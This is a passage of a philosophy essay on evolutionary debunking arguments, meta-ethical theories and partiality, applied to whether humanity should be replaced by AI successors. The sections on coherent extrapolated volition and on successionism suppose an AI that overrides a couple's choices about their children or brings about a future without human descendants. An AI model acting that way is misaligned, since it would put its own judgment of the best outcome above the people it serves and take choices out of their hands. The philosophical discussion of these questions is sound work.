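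The usual answer is that no source of belief could pass a test that forbids relying on that source. In Klenk's example, someone who doubts her mathematical beliefs uses mathematics to check them, by working out the 42nd decimal place of pi and comparing her result with what she takes to be the truth. We also check our eyesight by looking and our memories by remembering, so a realist may reasonably ask why we should have to assess our moral beliefs without relying on any of them.

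This is a fair defense of ethics as a whole, but it doesn't help Ana with her particular wish. Checking a sum by a different method can reveal a mistake because the second answer may differ from the first. But if Ana checks her wish for descendants against the assumption that having descendants is good, the wish can hardly fail.

Klenk discusses Andrew Moon's attempt to say when we may rely on a belief that has come under suspicion. In one case, I take a pill that destroys the reasoning of 95 per cent of the people who take it, but a scientist I trust has already told me that I am one of the immune 5 per cent. Moon thinks I needn't doubt my reasoning afterwards, as long as I remember what the scientist told me. In another case, I learn after dinner that my food contained a pill that ruins most people's colour vision. Nothing in the room has a standard colour, as a banana would, so I have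 no evidence to counter the doubt. Moon says he doesn't know whether realists are in as good a position as the person the scientist reassured.

Klenk argues that they aren't, and that even the assurance helps less than Moon supposes. Anton is immune and remembers hearing so from a scientist. Bert isn't immune, but he has an equally vivid false memory of such a conversation. Neither can tell whether his own memory is true. If only Anton may trust his memory, the reason must be a fact that neither man can detect, and many philosophers deny that such facts can affect what someone is justified in believing. Ana's position seems worse than Anton's, because nobody could have assured her that having descendants is good before evolution had influenced her. She has to assess the assumption with attitudes that evolution has already shaped.

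She could look for an argument that doesn't assume anything about reproduction. If her descendants would probably be happy, and happiness is good, then it is probably good for them to exist. But evolution may also explain why people think happiness is good.

### Whether evolution discredits only partiality

Some philosophers hope that evolutionary explanations will discredit certain moral beliefs and spare others. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the utilitarians de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) defend the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view of the universe". They accept that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families. But they don't think that selection explains belief in the impartial principle, because a creature that cared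 as much about strangers' young as about its own would probably leave few offspring.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer explain our knowledge of the impartial principle by our ability to reason. Reasoning helped our ancestors solve practical problems, but it also let people discover truths that didn't help them survive, much as people who learned to count sheep eventually proved theorems about prime numbers. Darwin suggested that if we had been like bees, we would have thought that mothers ought to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that even if this casts doubt on the moral rules of common sense, it doesn't undermine a principle as abstract as the utilitarian one. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, Ana's special concern for her own line loses its support, but the impartial principle that many successionists rely on does not.

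Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects that the impartial principle is useless by itself. It requires giving everyone's good the same weight, but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. To apply it, we need further beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad, and hardly any belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation. Kahane quotes Street's point that a creature who enjoyed breaking its bones would have left very few descendants. So if an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. If we can defend that belief despite its origin, an evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit partiality either.

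De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, we can't use debunking to choose between them and are left with whatever other reasons we had before. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great. If they find out that they admire him only because they were brainwashed, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great in any way, rather than go back to their disagreement.

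The same objection applies to Faggella, who expects artificial minds to enjoy bliss we can't imagine. He relies on the belief that bliss is good, and natural selection explains that belief at least as well as it explains Ana's wish for descendants. If evolutionary origins discredit both attitudes, neither Ana nor Faggella has any reason left to think the future they want would be good.

Utilitarians could answer that pain and pleasure are special, because anyone who feels pain knows directly that it is bad. Street responds with the case of a patient who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in his broken leg. If we still call the sensation pain, he no longer seems to have a reason to get rid of it. If we call a sensation pain only when someone dislikes it, its badness depends partly on an attitude, and the realist hasn't found a value independent of attitudes. Even if this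 argument fails, a mother might claim to know her baby's value just as directly, by holding him. The same claim about a descendant in the year 3000 would be much less convincing.

Kahane observes that writers' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already hold. He recommends being equally sceptical of evolutionary "just so stories" and of "just not so stories", in which someone confidently asserts that evolution can't explain a belief.

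In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with the paper it discusses, Crisp (2025) argues that special concern for one's family can resist debunking. Sidgwick thought it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to other people whose happiness depends on us equally. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. He accepts de Lazari-Radek and Singer's warning that feeling a judgement strongly doesn't show it to be true, but says the warning applies equally to impartial benevolence. He also notes that the usefulness of mathematical ability doesn't undermine our justification for believing that 7 + 5 = 12, so an attitude's survival value can't be enough to discredit it.

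Yet Crisp has become more sympathetic to debunking in cases where everything depends on *who* benefits. Suppose two outcomes differ only in that I do better in the first and an innocent stranger does better in the second. He is now inclined to debunk the thought that I have reason to prefer the first. He is much more confident that it is irrational to waste value for no reason. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants are prepared to sacrifice value for nothing and another whose inhabitants do not care whether a benefit is their own, and he finds it easier to doubt the rationality of those who waste value. He holds these views tentatively, because he thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement when they disagree with others who are equally well placed to know.

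Crisp is writing about self-interest, but we can apply his distinction to Ana. She wants there to be people living good lives in the distant future, and she wants some of them to be her descendants. His doubts about identity apply only to the second wish. A successionist could extend them to the wish that those people be human, but he would still have to show that being human matters only as a label, the way being Ana's descendant seems to matter to a stranger.

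### Where a wish comes from and whether to keep it

One reader replied to Panickssery's post by describing another of their hardwired preferences, which is to defeat and hurt people who vigorously oppose them. The reader works very hard to set this preference aside, and thinks everyone struggles against some inherited impulses while embracing others.

Another reader called the analogy with aggression misleading, because aggression was once useful but now undermines many of our other aims, whereas we can often keep a preference without sacrificing anything else. Someone then defended the comparison by arguing that a preference for humans does require sacrifices. People who also want joy in all its forms and a great diversity of minds may have to give up some of each to fill the world with human beings. The same person added that having an innate drive is different from consciously endorsing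 it.

To endorse a preference, in this sense, is to want on reflection to keep it and act on it. Ana might gladly take a harmless pill that removed her quick temper but refuse an equally harmless one that removed her wish for descendants, even if she believed that evolution was just as responsible for the temper as for the wish. So when Panickssery calls her preference hardwired, she explains why she has it, but not whether she should keep it. Her refusal to trade her relatives for better people does show that she endorses it.

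Endorsing a wish doesn't make it evidence of what is good. Suppose Ana thinks carefully and decides that she is glad to want descendants. She assessed the wish by relying on her other attitudes, and if Street is right, evolution has influenced those too. She has learned that the wish fits with the rest of what she cares about, but not that the world would be better for containing those descendants. The fit still matters if she is deciding whether to devote part of her life to the wish.

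Someone who endorses her own preference for humanity's survival may not know how much she is endorsing. On Street's account, the tendency to treat outsiders worse may have spread partly because it directed help towards genetic relatives, which is also why people favour their families. She may be happy to love her own children more than other people's, but ashamed to find that she cares less about strangers of a different race. The evolutionary history doesn't settle whether wanting the future to belong to human beings is more like loving her family or more like prejudice. She might consider whether she would still want humans to inherit the future if this meant mistreating artificial minds that could suffer, or whether she only wants humanity to have a place in it.

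Her answer may also change with experience. The reader who raised the comparison with aggression pointed out that people can love those who aren't their biological kin, and thought it possible to create beings that evoke more love than humans do. But before considering it, the reader would want to meet a successor and feel the same joy as when watching a young human play and learn.

### If nobody claimed that the preference tracks the truth

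A debunking argument undermines the support for a belief. Panickssery never offered her preference as support for a belief about what is right, so there is no such support to undermine. If someone objects that she opposes humanity's replacement only because of how her ancestors evolved, she can reply that she already said roughly that.

How well this reply defends the preference depends on what a desire is. If Oddie is right that desires are appearances of value, Ana's descendants may still seem good to her after she stops treating that appearance as evidence. If a desire is a set of dispositions, as Döring and Eker think, learning where it came from doesn't refute it, just as learning why she is right-handed wouldn't refute her right-handedness.

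Gregory's theory makes her position less secure, because it identifies her desire to raise children with a belief about her reasons. If realism is true of such reasons, and an evolutionary explanation removes her justification for thinking she has a reason to raise children, it also removes her justification for the desire. She couldn't avoid this by saying that she merely wants children, because wanting them would already commit her to a claim about reasons. She would have to find another justification for thinking she has a reason, or argue that her reasons depend on what she cares about.

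This gives successionists little support because, as Kahane stresses, debunking arguments don't show whether a moral claim is true. If Ana had a reason, independent of her wish, to think it would be good for her line to continue, she still has it.

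## Theories on which what is right depends on what people value

An evolutionary explanation undermines Ana's wish only if there is a truth about value, independent of what anyone wants, that the wish could get wrong. Several anti-realist theories deny that there is such a truth. If one of them is correct, the second step of the argument from wanting descendants is false, or at least badly put. If wishes like Ana's are what make her descendants' existence good, her wish can hardly be irrelevant to whether it is good.

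### From wanting to value

According to simple subjectivism, something is good relative to me if I want it, and there is nothing more to its being good. Because Ana wants to have descendants, their existence is good relative to her. She could misjudge what she wants or how to get it, but she couldn't be wrong to want it. In the same way, a worthy successor is good relative to Faggella because he hopes for one. If Ana says that humanity's survival would be better and Faggella says that replacement would be, both are right and neither contradicts the other, which is strange because they seem to disagree.

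Most philosophers in this tradition want to allow for more mistakes. Peter Railton holds that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want in his actual circumstances. For example, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk would want himself to want clear liquids if he understood his condition. On this ideal-adviser theory, Ana's adviser starts from Ana's psychology, including her wish, but can overrule the wish, for example if the adviser knows that having children would make Ana miserable.

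Railton's theory explains what is good for Ana. He explains moral rightness separately, by what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Her wish bears on what is right in this sense, but only as one person's among billions. A realist utilitarian who cares about satisfying people's wishes would give it much the same weight.

David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, on his account, is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value them. If Ana would refuse a pill that removed her wish for descendants, she probably values having them. She could still be mistaken in valuing this, because Lewis's ideal conditions involve imagining the thing as fully as possible, and she may never have imagined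 her descendants' lives in any detail.

Lewis also asks who "we" are. If "we" includes both Ana and Faggella, and they would value different futures even under ideal conditions, there may be no shared value to decide between those futures. If "we" means only people like Ana, then survival is a value only for them. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls such failures to converge a recurring problem for dispositional theories.

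Michael Smith accepts the risk. He thinks that what I have reason to do is what my fully rational self would want me to do, and that claims about reasons presuppose that all fully rational people would agree. They might agree that a parent should save her own child first, in which case Ana and Ben would both be right about the lifeboat. But if fully rational people would disagree about replacing humanity, then however much Ana and Faggella care, neither has a reason of the kind Smith describes.

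Street's constructivism doesn't require such agreement. According to *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, she defines it as the view that whether something is a reason for an agent depends on that agent's normative point of view. Street illustrates how someone can be wrong about her own reasons on such a view. Suppose a judgement about my reasons is true if I would still make it in reflective equilibrium, the state I would reach by adjusting my judgements until they fitted together. Then any one of my present judgements can be false. But the constructivist denies that there are truths about my reasons that don't depend on my evaluative attitudes as a whole.

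Ana, for example, might want her line to continue and also believe that nobody should create a person to satisfy a wish of their own. If these conflict, she has to give one up, and which one depends on what else she values and how firmly. If she had to give up the wish, she would have been mistaken in thinking that it gave her a reason, but the mistake would consist only in the wish's conflict with the rest of her outlook. Much of that outlook came from evolution, but since Ana's reasons depend on it, Street does not have to explain a lucky match between her outlook and her reasons.

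Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold, roughly, that someone who calls humanity's survival good is expressing an attitude in favour of it or, on Gibbard's account, accepting a norm or plan. She isn't reporting that she has the attitude, so an expressivist needn't agree that survival is good *because* people want it. Blackburn treats "cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" as another moral judgement, which expresses opposition to cruelty even in a world where people like it. Ana could similarly say that humanity's survival would be good even if nobody cared, and would be expressing support for survival in that case too.

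Her wish for descendants doesn't by itself commit her to calling the outcome good. She may want descendants the way she wants a window seat, without thinking that anyone should favour the outcome. If she does judge it good, she can still admit that she might be mistaken. Blackburn would take her to be acknowledging that a better-informed or more sympathetic outlook might not include this attitude. For an expressivist, then, the second step is itself a judgement about value. Someone who says that her wish doesn't track what is right is declining to rely on such wishes when deciding what to approve of.

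On theories where value depends on idealised preferences, Ana's present wish is evidence about what is good relative to her, because it indicates what she would want after ideal reflection. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 per cent of people who want descendants would still want them after such reflection, and that 20 per cent of people who don't would come to want them. If half of all people want descendants, and Ana didn't know which half she was in, she should think it 45 per cent likely that she would want them after reflection (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2). Noticing that she does want them should raise her estimate to 70 per cent. The second step is false as long as people who want descendants now are more likely than others to want them after reflection. On these theories, the origin of her wish matters only if learning about it would change her mind.

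### Could everyone be required to make helium?

In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts theories by whether people could fully understand what they should do and still not care about it. His "should" covers every consideration that bears on a decision, moral or not. On the view he calls externalist realism, people could understand and not care. For example, philosophers might prove that the most important thing anyone can do is to maximise the amount of helium. People would follow the proof and accept it, but feel no inclination to make helium. Some might make it out of duty, but they would not expect to see its appeal later, because they would already understand everything there was to understand about it.

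On internalist realism, anyone who fully understood what was good would be moved by it. If helium were the highest good, aliens who understood this could get us to understand it too, without tricks or force, and we would then want to make helium. Carlsmith finds this the most intuitive kind of realism, but he can't see how just learning a fact could change someone's motives regardless of what she cared about before.

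Internalist anti-realism also connects understanding with motivation, but it makes what I should do depend on what I would care about if I fully understood the world and the consequences of my actions. On this view, nobody should maximise helium unless their own concerns would lead them to do so.

Carlsmith compares the three positions by applying them to Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips.

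| Position | Does what you should do depend on your current values? | Would ideal understanding bring your values into line with it? | What should Clippy do? | What would Clippy want on ideal reflection? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | No | No | Promote flourishing, or whatever is truly good | Paperclips | Cuts the link between understanding and motivation |
| Internalist realism | No | Yes | Promote flourishing, or whatever is truly good | Flourishing, or whatever is truly good | Hard to explain how the facts could change anyone's values in this way |
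| Internalist anti-realism | Yes | Yes | Make paperclips | Paperclips | Implies that Clippy should make paperclips |

Suppose that Ana should help machines replace humanity. If externalist realism is true, she might fully understand this and still be horrified by it. If internalist realism is true, fully understanding it would motivate her to help. If internalist anti-realism is true, she should help the machines only because something she already cares about, such as reducing suffering, would lead her to do so. The argument from wanting descendants makes most sense to someone who fears that externalist realism is true, because only then could a person fully understand what she should do and remain permanently opposed to it.

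Carlsmith says that in his own life the distinction between externalist realism and the two internalist positions matters more than the one between realism and anti-realism. He imagines waking in Hell, where guards tell him that God wills his confinement and that he mustn't resist. On either internalist position, he can be sure that his wisest self would endorse whatever he should do, whether that is submitting or trying to escape. On externalist realism, he might be required to submit for reasons that no amount of wisdom would make compelling to him.

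One reader of the essay pointed out that Carlsmith's two yes-or-no questions allow a fourth position, on which what I should do depends on my current values even though I would feel alienated from it if I fully understood it. The reader compared this to mathematics, where the woman who typed 7,919 into a program chose which number to ask about but had no influence on whether it was prime. My values might similarly determine which standard applies to me, while what that standard requires doesn't depend on my attitudes at all. Ana's concern for her family might mean that she should aim at "whatever is best for my descendants", even if she wouldn't recognise what that was or could never bring herself to want it. It might be, for example, a life spent entirely inside a computer.

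In *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) defends externalism by denying that what we should do could have been just anything. He thinks the basic truths about value are necessary and, if we can know them at all, we can know them without observation. Unless we are sceptics, we already know that pain is bad and that helium isn't the ultimate good. An externalist can therefore rule out an obligation to maximise helium because people matter and helium doesn't. Yetter Chappell considers this a better explanation than the internalist's, which is that we would never come to care about helium that much. Externalism also lets him say that someone who wanted only helium, even after ideal reflection, would be wrong.

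He adds that externalists can allow for milder surprises. He gives some credence to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, although he is nearly certain that he wouldn't accept it even after ideal reflection. He thinks it could still be true, and that a theory on which ideal reflection is infallible wrongly rules this out.

His reply should reassure Ana about helium, provided she accepts that people have some knowledge of value, which Street's evolutionary argument gives reason to doubt. It is less reassuring about succession, because Faggella could agree that people are what matter but count sufficiently impressive machines as people. Even a reasonable person's idealised self might then be surprised by the answer to whether the best future is human.

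### Which Ana has authority?

Suppose Ana wants grandchildren and wants them born without genetic enhancement, but would prefer enhanced ones if she were better informed. On simple subjectivism, her actual preference determines what is good relative to her, while on most idealising theories her informed preference does. Either answer is hard to accept without knowing why the two preferences differ.

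Perhaps Ana opposes enhancement because she thinks it would leave her grandchildren infertile, and her informed self knows that it wouldn't. She should then defer to her informed self, because her objection was a means to something she wanted, the continuation of her line, and it rested on a factual mistake. It would also be sensible to defer if she had never thought about what a preventable disease would be like for a six-year-old and her informed self had imagined it vividly.

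But suppose the informed Ana learned about enhancement by living among enhanced people for thirty years, and gradually stopped caring whether a grandchild has her own mother's crooked teeth and quick temper. Another Ana might spend those years helping to raise unenhanced grandchildren, learn the same facts afterwards, and care about the resemblance as much as ever. Both are fully informed. They differ because they learned things in a different order, and we can't tell from the facts they learned which order was right.

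Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that this kind of problem limits how useful idealised selves are. If Clippy's programmers had written its goal in one identifiable place, we could make Clippy cleverer and check that the goal was still there. But human values are a tangle of desires, habits and principles, which the theorist wants idealisation to make coherent. She can't test a method of idealising by whether it preserves the person's true values, because on her theory those values are whatever the correct method produces.

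Carlsmith considers a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too has to decide whether his idealised self has read it. He would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. He could let his present attitudes choose the method of idealisation, but he may be conflicted about methods too. If he leaves the choice to his idealised attitudes, he reasons in a circle, because he needs a method of idealisation to find out what those attitudes are.

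Full information may also require a mind very unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic machines. Asked whether they are conscious, this self replies that the closest short answer is no, but he insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. If Ana's informed self recommended replacing humanity with something Ana couldn't understand, she might not trust the recommendation any more than if it had come from Faggella.

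Carlsmith still thinks people can learn from their possible selves. If almost every version of him, however idealised, would refuse to spend his life eating bricks, he thinks doing so would be a mistake. Where the versions disagree, he treats them as advisers, and thinks he has to choose which to follow and so help to determine what he values. A reader of his essay added that adopting the result of some process of reflection is riskier for people who are already sure what they care about, because they could lose it, than for people with few firm convictions.

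On this approach, Ana should defer to her informed self about infertility and disease, since she can see by her own standards that she was making a mistake. She needn't defer about the family resemblance. Railton's version of the theory also leaves her more room than it may seem to, because the informed Ana advises the actual one and doesn't have to recommend her own tastes. Knowing how much pleasure Ana would take in a grandchild who looked like her mother, she might want Ana to go on wanting one. (Whether this would be fair to the grandchild is a different matter.)

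One person who replied to Panickssery's post had been through such a change. In 2010 he held core values that he now flatly rejects, and he would have been horrified by the person he had become by 2025. He fought some of the changes for months as they happened, but he now fully endorses them. He expects to change again in ways that would horrify him now but that he will later endorse, so he doubts that people improve only by steps they approve of at the time.

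His experience counts against giving the present self a veto, since his younger self would have vetoed changes that he later approved of. But his approval is weak evidence that the changes were improvements. A person who had joined a cult would also approve of having joined, because she would judge the change by the values the cult gave her. An account of what he came to see would help, if it used terms that his younger self could have recognised as relevant. If Ana's informed self can say only "you would agree if you were me", Ana has learned nothing new.

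### When humanity's preferences are idealised

Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies idealisation to everyone at once. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act on the wishes that cohered. Such an AI could stop a couple from having the unenhanced child they wanted if most people would disapprove on reflection, as one of Panickssery's readers feared.

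The objection to this depends on whether Ana would share the majority's view after reflecting. If she would, the AI is overruling the actual Ana in favour of her idealised self, and the question is whether that self has authority over her. But she might reflect as long and as well as everyone else and still want unenhanced grandchildren, in which case the AI is overruling her idealised preference too. If internalist anti-realism is true, she has made no mistake that the majority has avoided. It may be true relative to them that enhancement is best and true relative to her that it isn't, so the AI would be imposing other people's values on her without correcting hers.

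Defenders of the proposal could answer that the AI should act only where extrapolated wishes largely agree, and that strong opposition from a minority would count as disagreement. This condition would protect Ana if the AI's only options are to forbid enhancement or require it for everyone. It would protect her less if the majority regards her choice as cruelty to a child, since few people think a minority's strong wish to be cruel should block a rule against cruelty.

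Another reader wondered why Panickssery needed to argue her case. If her essay could persuade humanity not to value enhancement, an AI extrapolating humanity's wishes should already have taken the argument into account. Someone replied that the result might depend heavily on where the extrapolation began and who had influence within it, which would give people a strong incentive to change opinions beforehand. If that is right, the output partly reflects who campaigned most effectively before the AI was switched on. A person whose wish for descendants matters to her would then have good reason to campaign, and equally good reason to doubt that the output showed what humanity really wants.

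### Coherent people with terrible aims

If reasons depend on what people value, someone with consistent but appalling values seems to have reason to act on them. Philosophers often discuss an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing people for fun and would still value it however much he reflected. On Street's constructivism, he has reason to torture. Clippy, though not cruel, raises the same problem because it would kill a man if his body contained useful metal. A successionist who coherently wants humanity gone also raises it. If he is not mistaken about the facts or about what he cares about, then relative to his own values he should work for human extinction.

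Street accepts that such people, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, are possible, but she argues that they would be very unlike anyone we know. According to a comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply about Caligula is that we must set aside certain linguistic intuitions. This seems fair, because when we say that Caligula "shouldn't" torture people, we may be condemning him, and a constructivist can condemn him as fiercely as anyone. Her theory rules out only the further claim that he is overlooking a reason he has regardless of what he values.

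Some anti-realists try to avoid even this concession. They can let "should" refer to the speaker's values, so that "Clippy shouldn't kill Bob" is true when a human being says it. A reader of Carlsmith's helium essay suggested that "Clippy should do this" means roughly "the moral theory I endorse tells Clippy to do this, and hooray for that theory". On that account, nobody who cares about Bob has to say that Clippy should kill him. Carlsmith doubts that these readings of "should" change much. We can fight Clippy or trade with it, but we can show it only that it cares about the wrong things by our standards.

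Someone who makes the argument from wanting descendants isn't trying to show her opponents that they are mistaken, so she is no worse off if she accepts an anti-realist theory on which their values aren't mistaken. Such a theory would disappoint anyone who wanted to tell those opponents that extinction is wrong whatever they think.

### Agony and future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that these theories fail even when only one person's interests are at stake. A man might know that he will be in agony next year unless he takes a harmless pill now, and still have no desire to avoid the agony after thinking carefully with all the relevant information. If his reasons depend entirely on what he would now want after ideal deliberation, he has no reason to take the pill. Parfit found this impossible to believe, and concluded that the agony gives the man a reason to take the pill whatever he wants.

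A subjectivist can reply that nobody who vividly imagined the agony would remain indifferent to it. That is very likely true of human beings, but Parfit could stipulate that this man is different. The subjectivist can instead count the desires the man will have when the pain begins, since agony seems to involve desperately wanting it to stop. This gives him a reason to take the pill, but his reasons then no longer depend only on his present point of view. If future desires count, Ana may have reason to provide for wishes she doesn't have yet and would now reject, like those that Panickssery's reader expects to acquire.

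*Rationality and Time* (Parfit 1984) discusses the claim that, in our concern for our own interests, we should give equal weight to all parts of our future. Parfit's best-known example of someone who violates it is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will come on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Most people think he is irrational, even though his preferences may be consistent and he knows that Tuesday's agony will hurt as much as any other.

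Street defended this man in a 2009 paper, and Yetter Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes the two ways Street interprets him. In one, his indifference disappears at midnight, when Tuesday begins. His earlier self would then be plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self would be trying to undo the plot. It would be almost as if a different person occupied his body once a week, so his case would no longer be a clear example of one person making an irrational choice for himself.

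Alternatively, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street says that if we imagine this in detail, he seems much less irrational. He feels the pain but is calmly detached from it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so he may not suffer in the usual way. If pain won't bother him on Tuesday, it makes sense for him to schedule painful operations for that day.

Yetter Chappell objects that this changes the example. If the man's psychology shifts once a week, he could be locked in a dungeon without a calendar, notice that he had stopped minding pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference would then be responding to a difference in how pain affects him. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such, Yetter Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the experiences and, if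 necessary, convince him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

This is a good reply to the claim that the man looks reasonable on closer inspection. It doesn't refute constructivism, because Street can accept that a man who really would choose Tuesday has reason to, and can say that we react as we do because we all care about suffering on every day of the week. Parfit was impatient with explanations of this kind. In *What Matters about Meta-Ethics*, Schroeder reports that he admitted the intuitive force of some apparent counterexamples to his own theory and tried to explain it away, and that Parfit took this as a sign that Schroeder didn't really accept the theory. But someone can feel that the Müller-Lyer lines are unequal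 and still have a good explanation of why they aren't. Explanations like Street's should be judged by whether they are better than Parfit's, which requires a truth about reasons that holds independently of anyone's concerns and a way for us to know it.

A successionist might compare Ana to the man who ignores Tuesdays. If two future populations would have equally good lives and she prefers the first only because it is human, he could say that her preference, like the man's, depends on a bare label. On Street's theory the comparison doesn't count against her preference, since a preference can refer to a bare label and still give its owner reasons. On a theory like Railton's or Lewis's, the comparison amounts to a prediction that Ana would lose the preference if she imagined both populations fully. She might lose it, or she might find that she cares about more than the label, for instance that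 the humans would remember her or sing songs that her grandmother sang.

In *Alienation and the Metaphysics of Normativity*, Samuel groups together subjectivists, constructivists and expressivists of Blackburn's kind because they put the agent first when they explain what reasons are. This makes it easy to see why Ana's reasons matter to her. But other people enter the explanation only indirectly, for example as objects of her attitudes, and Samuel thinks such theories risk estranging us from them. It would be chilling for Ana's grandson to hear that she took care of him because she would have valued him on reflection.

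An anti-realist can say that Ana would never give that answer, because she is thinking about the boy, and the theory only explains why his needs count as reasons for her. This is a reasonable defence of how she would think and feel, but it doesn't remove the implication that Samuel and Yetter Chappell both find unsatisfying. On the theory, if Ana didn't care about the boy, and wouldn't after any amount of reflection, his needs would give her no reason to help him.

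## Whether morality allows favouring one's own descendants and species

The argument from wanting descendants contrasts what Ana wants with what is right. Many philosophers would say she concedes too much by accepting this contrast. Under most moral theories other than utilitarianism, a mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, and under some it would be wrong not to. If Ana may favour her family, perhaps she may also oppose humanity's replacement, and her preference need not conflict with morality.

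### Permission to favour one's own

Ana could do more good by giving her savings to a hospital than by paying for her daughter's piano lessons. If she is still allowed to pay for the lessons, she has an agent-relative permission, which lets someone put her own concerns ahead of doing the most good. An agent-relative duty requires her to do something for particular people because of their connection with her. For example, most of us think Ana must feed her daughter even if a hungrier child lives next door.

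In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that each person may give her own concerns more weight than an impartial observer would, up to some limit. In a simplified form, Ana may do what she prefers unless

loss to others > M × gain to what she cares about

where M is the number of times more heavily she may count her own concerns. If M is 20, she may save her daughter when she could have saved fifteen strangers, but not when she could have saved thirty.

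This would protect Ana's preference for humanity if its successors would be only slightly better off than people, but not against the bliss that Faggella imagines, if that bliss is great enough and its absence counts as a loss to anyone. Shelly Kagan objected that the formula by itself would also let a man kill his rich uncle for the inheritance if he wanted the money enough, so the permission needs a separate rule against harming people. Under that rule, Ana may refuse to help build humanity's successors and may campaign against building them, but she may not harm people to prevent it.

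Even a generous permission to favour one's own family wouldn't refute the argument's third step. Ana has this permission because she has a daughter, and a powerful AI has no daughter. If the impartially best outcome didn't include Ana's descendants, the AI might do nothing wrong in bringing it about, and Ana might do nothing wrong in resisting it. Her descendants would be safe only if it were also wrong for the AI to override people's choices about their families. Some theories of rights imply that this is wrong, but the permission doesn't.

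Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to defend partiality by citing a permission. In his example, a man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he saves her both because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". She might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. A defender of permissions can answer that the man needn't think about permission during the rescue, but a philosopher may still ask afterwards whether the rescue was permissible.

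This is a fair answer, but Williams's example is also a problem for the argument from wanting descendants. The argument starts from Ana's wish for descendants, but when she saves her daughter she is thinking about the girl, so the wish may not be why she does it.

### Relationships with people who don't exist yet

If Ana's reason is that the girl is her daughter, we need to know why that is a reason. Scheffler argues in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for the other person, and that these reasons are genuine unless something is wrong with the relationship. Niko Kolodny, in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), argues that love consists in valuing a relationship and the person one has it with. If Ana loved her daughter only for being clever and funny, it would be hard to say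 why she shouldn't exchange her for a cleverer and funnier girl. On Kolodny's view, Ana's history with her daughter gives her a reason to love her that she doesn't have for the other girl. This fits Panickssery's refusal to trade her relatives for smarter and kinder people.

The trouble is that a relationship needs two people. Ana has sung her daughter to sleep and argued with her about bedtime, but she has no history with a great-great-grandchild, who may never exist. Her reasons as a parent seem to be conditional:

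For any child, if that child is Ana's, then Ana has a reason to look after it.

This was true before Ana had any children, and it gave her no reason to have one. Similarly, people who make promises have a reason to keep them, but that is no reason to make promises.

A conditional reason can still matter before the person it concerns exists. If Ana is pregnant, she has a reason to stop smoking now, because the smoke would harm the child she will soon have. If she expects to have great-grandchildren, she has a similar reason not to leave them a poisoned river. But she could avoid failing them either by cleaning up the river or by making sure they are never born, and the conditional reason doesn't favour one over the other.

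Ana might have a reason to continue her family line for the sake of someone who already exists. If her daughter longs for children, Ana has a reason to help her have them. The daughter may have a similar reason to help her own children, and so on for centuries. However, this reason disappears as soon as some generation would rather not have children, and nobody in any generation has a reason that concerns the line as a whole.

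Ana could also look forward to being a grandmother, much as a single person looks forward to being married. She would then have a reason to bring that relationship about, because it would be good to have. Many people probably have children for this reason, but it doesn't extend much beyond the descendants she could hope to meet. If she wants her line to last a thousand years, she must be attached to something else, perhaps the family itself. The family already exists and she belongs to it, so she can want it to continue without having a relationship with each future member. Several philosophers have proposed something similar about humanity.

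### Attachment to humanity

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will each live to a normal age, but that a collision will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. In another scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but humanity slowly dies out. He thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we do. A cancer researcher might see little point in continuing the research, and even music and conversation might come to seem empty. If so, the value we find in our lives depends on people who haven't been born. Handfield's *A good exit* quotes Scheffler's conclusion that humanity must have a future if "the very idea that things matter" is to keep a secure place in our thinking.

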